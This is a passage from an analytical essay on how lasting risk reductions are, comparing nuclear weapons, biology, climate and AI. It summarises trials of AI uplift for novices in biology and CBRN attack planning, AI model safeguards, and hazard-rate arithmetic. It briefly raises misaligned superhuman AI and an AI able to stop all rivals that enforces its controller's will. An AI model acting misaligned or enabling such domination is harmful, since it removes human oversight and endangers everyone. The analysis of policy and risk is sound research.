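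Stopping every rival would take worldwide monitoring, a barrier that would have to be maintained indefinitely. AI might do this cheaply and keep doing it, unlike the governments that let measles vaccination decline. But a system able to stop every rival could also enforce the wishes of whoever controlled it, so meeting the condition about rivals makes the condition about stable control more important.

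If the conditions are only partly met, AI could remain a lasting state risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the transition to highly capable AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the danger ended after the transition, halving that risk would lower the total probability of catastrophe to 5% over any time horizon.

Now suppose that AI leaves behind a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. The probability of a catastrophe during the passage or the following 200 years is then 39.7%. Halving the risk of the passage lowers this to 36.3%, while halving the later hazard rate lowers it to 26.3%. A small yearly risk can therefore make lasting barriers more valuable than a safer passage.

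The step-risk view is most convincing about the danger that the first AI systems to exceed human abilities will be misaligned. That danger might largely be over once people have built such systems and found a way to be confident in them. The view is less convincing about misuse, which stays possible as long as someone can build or run a dangerous model.

### AI and the skill barrier in biology

AI could also affect how long gains last in other fields. The eradication of smallpox is secure partly because few people have the skill to re-create the virus. If AI supplied skills that once took years to learn, it would shorten reconstitution times in biology and let more people try. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the extra ability someone gains from AI compared with using the internet alone.

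*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest published trial of hands-on skill, found little uplift from AI. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that modelled the skills needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet.

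Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the tasks, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

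AI helped much more with work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who used only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that people were not yet using them well.

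These two results are compatible if AI passes on explicit knowledge much better than tacit knowledge, as Chan and colleagues conclude in their review of the field. They also cite a later analysis arguing that trials like the one by Hong's group understate the danger, because the tacit-knowledge barrier is lower than people assume.

Several studies of whether AI models help people plan attacks have produced null results. Two early ones, from OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, found no statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon ran a much larger study of an unreleased model, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 people with limited training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without the model.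 Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it.

The model gave material uplift only in the radiological category, and uplift was smallest in biology. After the company added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the threshold in any category. But the threshold was demanding because an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. The biology result therefore rules out a large, consistent benefit in this exercise, but not a small one. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions.

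Some critics object to testing novices at all. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the trial by Hong's group, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Two exercises at Anthropic tested whether AI could substitute for specialist knowledge among people who were already biologists. Each biologist worked with an expert in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease.

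In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist had outscored all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with a newer model, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

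These exercises suggest that AI can replace some knowledge that takes years to acquire, at least on paper. The two exercises had only six and five teams, and every team had AI, so the time saved is an estimate rather than a comparison with a control group. Plans for biological catastrophes also fell short in a separate trial reported in June, where five teams of non-experts reported moderate to high uplift on most steps but none produced a plan without critical gaps.

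Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the newest study, compares how much two AI models helped novices with a written plan. Reflection's own model, Beam, helped less than Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every participant had one of the two models, so the study cannot show whether either provided uplift over the internet. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

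All this evidence goes out of date quickly. Hong's and Zhang's groups tested AI models from mid-2025, and today's models are much more capable. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe an AI-directed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

### What this means for gains in other fields

The invented stockpile example illustrates how much uplift could matter. Destroying the stockpile lowered the probability of a catastrophe over 50 years from 39.3% to 27.9%, if people decided to rebuild at a rate of 2% a year. Nobody has shown that AI raises that rate in proportion to the uplift in these studies, but if it did, an uplift of 1.4, the central estimate from the laboratory trial, would raise the probability to 29.3%. An uplift of 2.62, the top of that trial's range, would raise it to 32.2%. The 4.16 measured for work at a computer would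 raise it to about 34%, eliminating more than half the benefit of destroying the stockpile.

This narrows the contrast between AI and biology, because progress in AI could make an old removal, such as the eradication of smallpox, less durable even if biologists changed nothing. Barriers around AI models therefore help to protect that eradication. For example, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company's Fable 5 model passes requests about virology and other sensitive areas to a different model. But such a barrier covers only one company's customers. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

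The link between AI and nuclear weapons is probably weaker. AI might replace some of the skill needed to design weapons, but it can't supply plutonium. AI also helps people who protect against biological hazards, as the crop disease exercises show, and they can work openly and use the best models. Whether it helps them more than attackers depends partly on how quickly they can turn a good plan into vaccines, filters and tests.

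### The four fields compared

Entries in italics are judgements. The others are measurements or published estimates, or simple calculations from them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock that people can destroy | Warheads, plutonium and enriched uranium | Known virus collections, but *not most natural pathogens* | CO2 in the air, *at high cost* | Chips and factories, and *model weights if nobody else has a copy* |
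| Upkeep | *Guards, inspections and restraint* | *Vaccination, laboratory security and screening of DNA orders* | *Little for CO2 in deep rock, constant for laws* | *Constant, with new work for each model* |
| Reconstitution time | *Days to months for stored warheads*, 3 to 10 years for the first six countries to test a bomb | Six months for one specialist laboratory to make horsepox, *unknown for other groups* | Nine days to emit another gigatonne of CO2 at the 2025 rate | *Months for a deleted model*, ten years or more without chips and factories |
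| Trend in the cost of remaking | *Roughly flat in recent decades* | Down 9–17% a year for DNA, *unknown for skill* | *Little change for fossil fuel* | Down by a factor of 2 to 50 a year, with 10 as Epoch AI's best guess |
| Growth of the hazard | Usable warheads up about 0.5% a year since 2017 | *More people able to do dangerous work, at an unknown rate* | 0.27 °C of warming a decade | *Fast, but with no agreed unit* |

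AI stands out most clearly in how fast the cost of remaking the hazard falls. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the cost of an AI capability halves each year, while the cost of making DNA falls much more slowly. Governments could dismantle AI chips and factories but could not destroy every natural pathogen, so AI does not stand out as a hazard with no stock to destroy. Its reconstitution time is not always the shortest either, because the world's emissions can replace a gigatonne of CO2 in nine days.

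The argument that AI is an outlier relies heavily on the AI entries for upkeep and growth of the hazard, but both are judgements. Researchers could measure upkeep instead by recording how much extra safety work each new model needs. Growth of the hazard is harder to measure because it depends on what the models can do, what people use them for and how well others have prepared.
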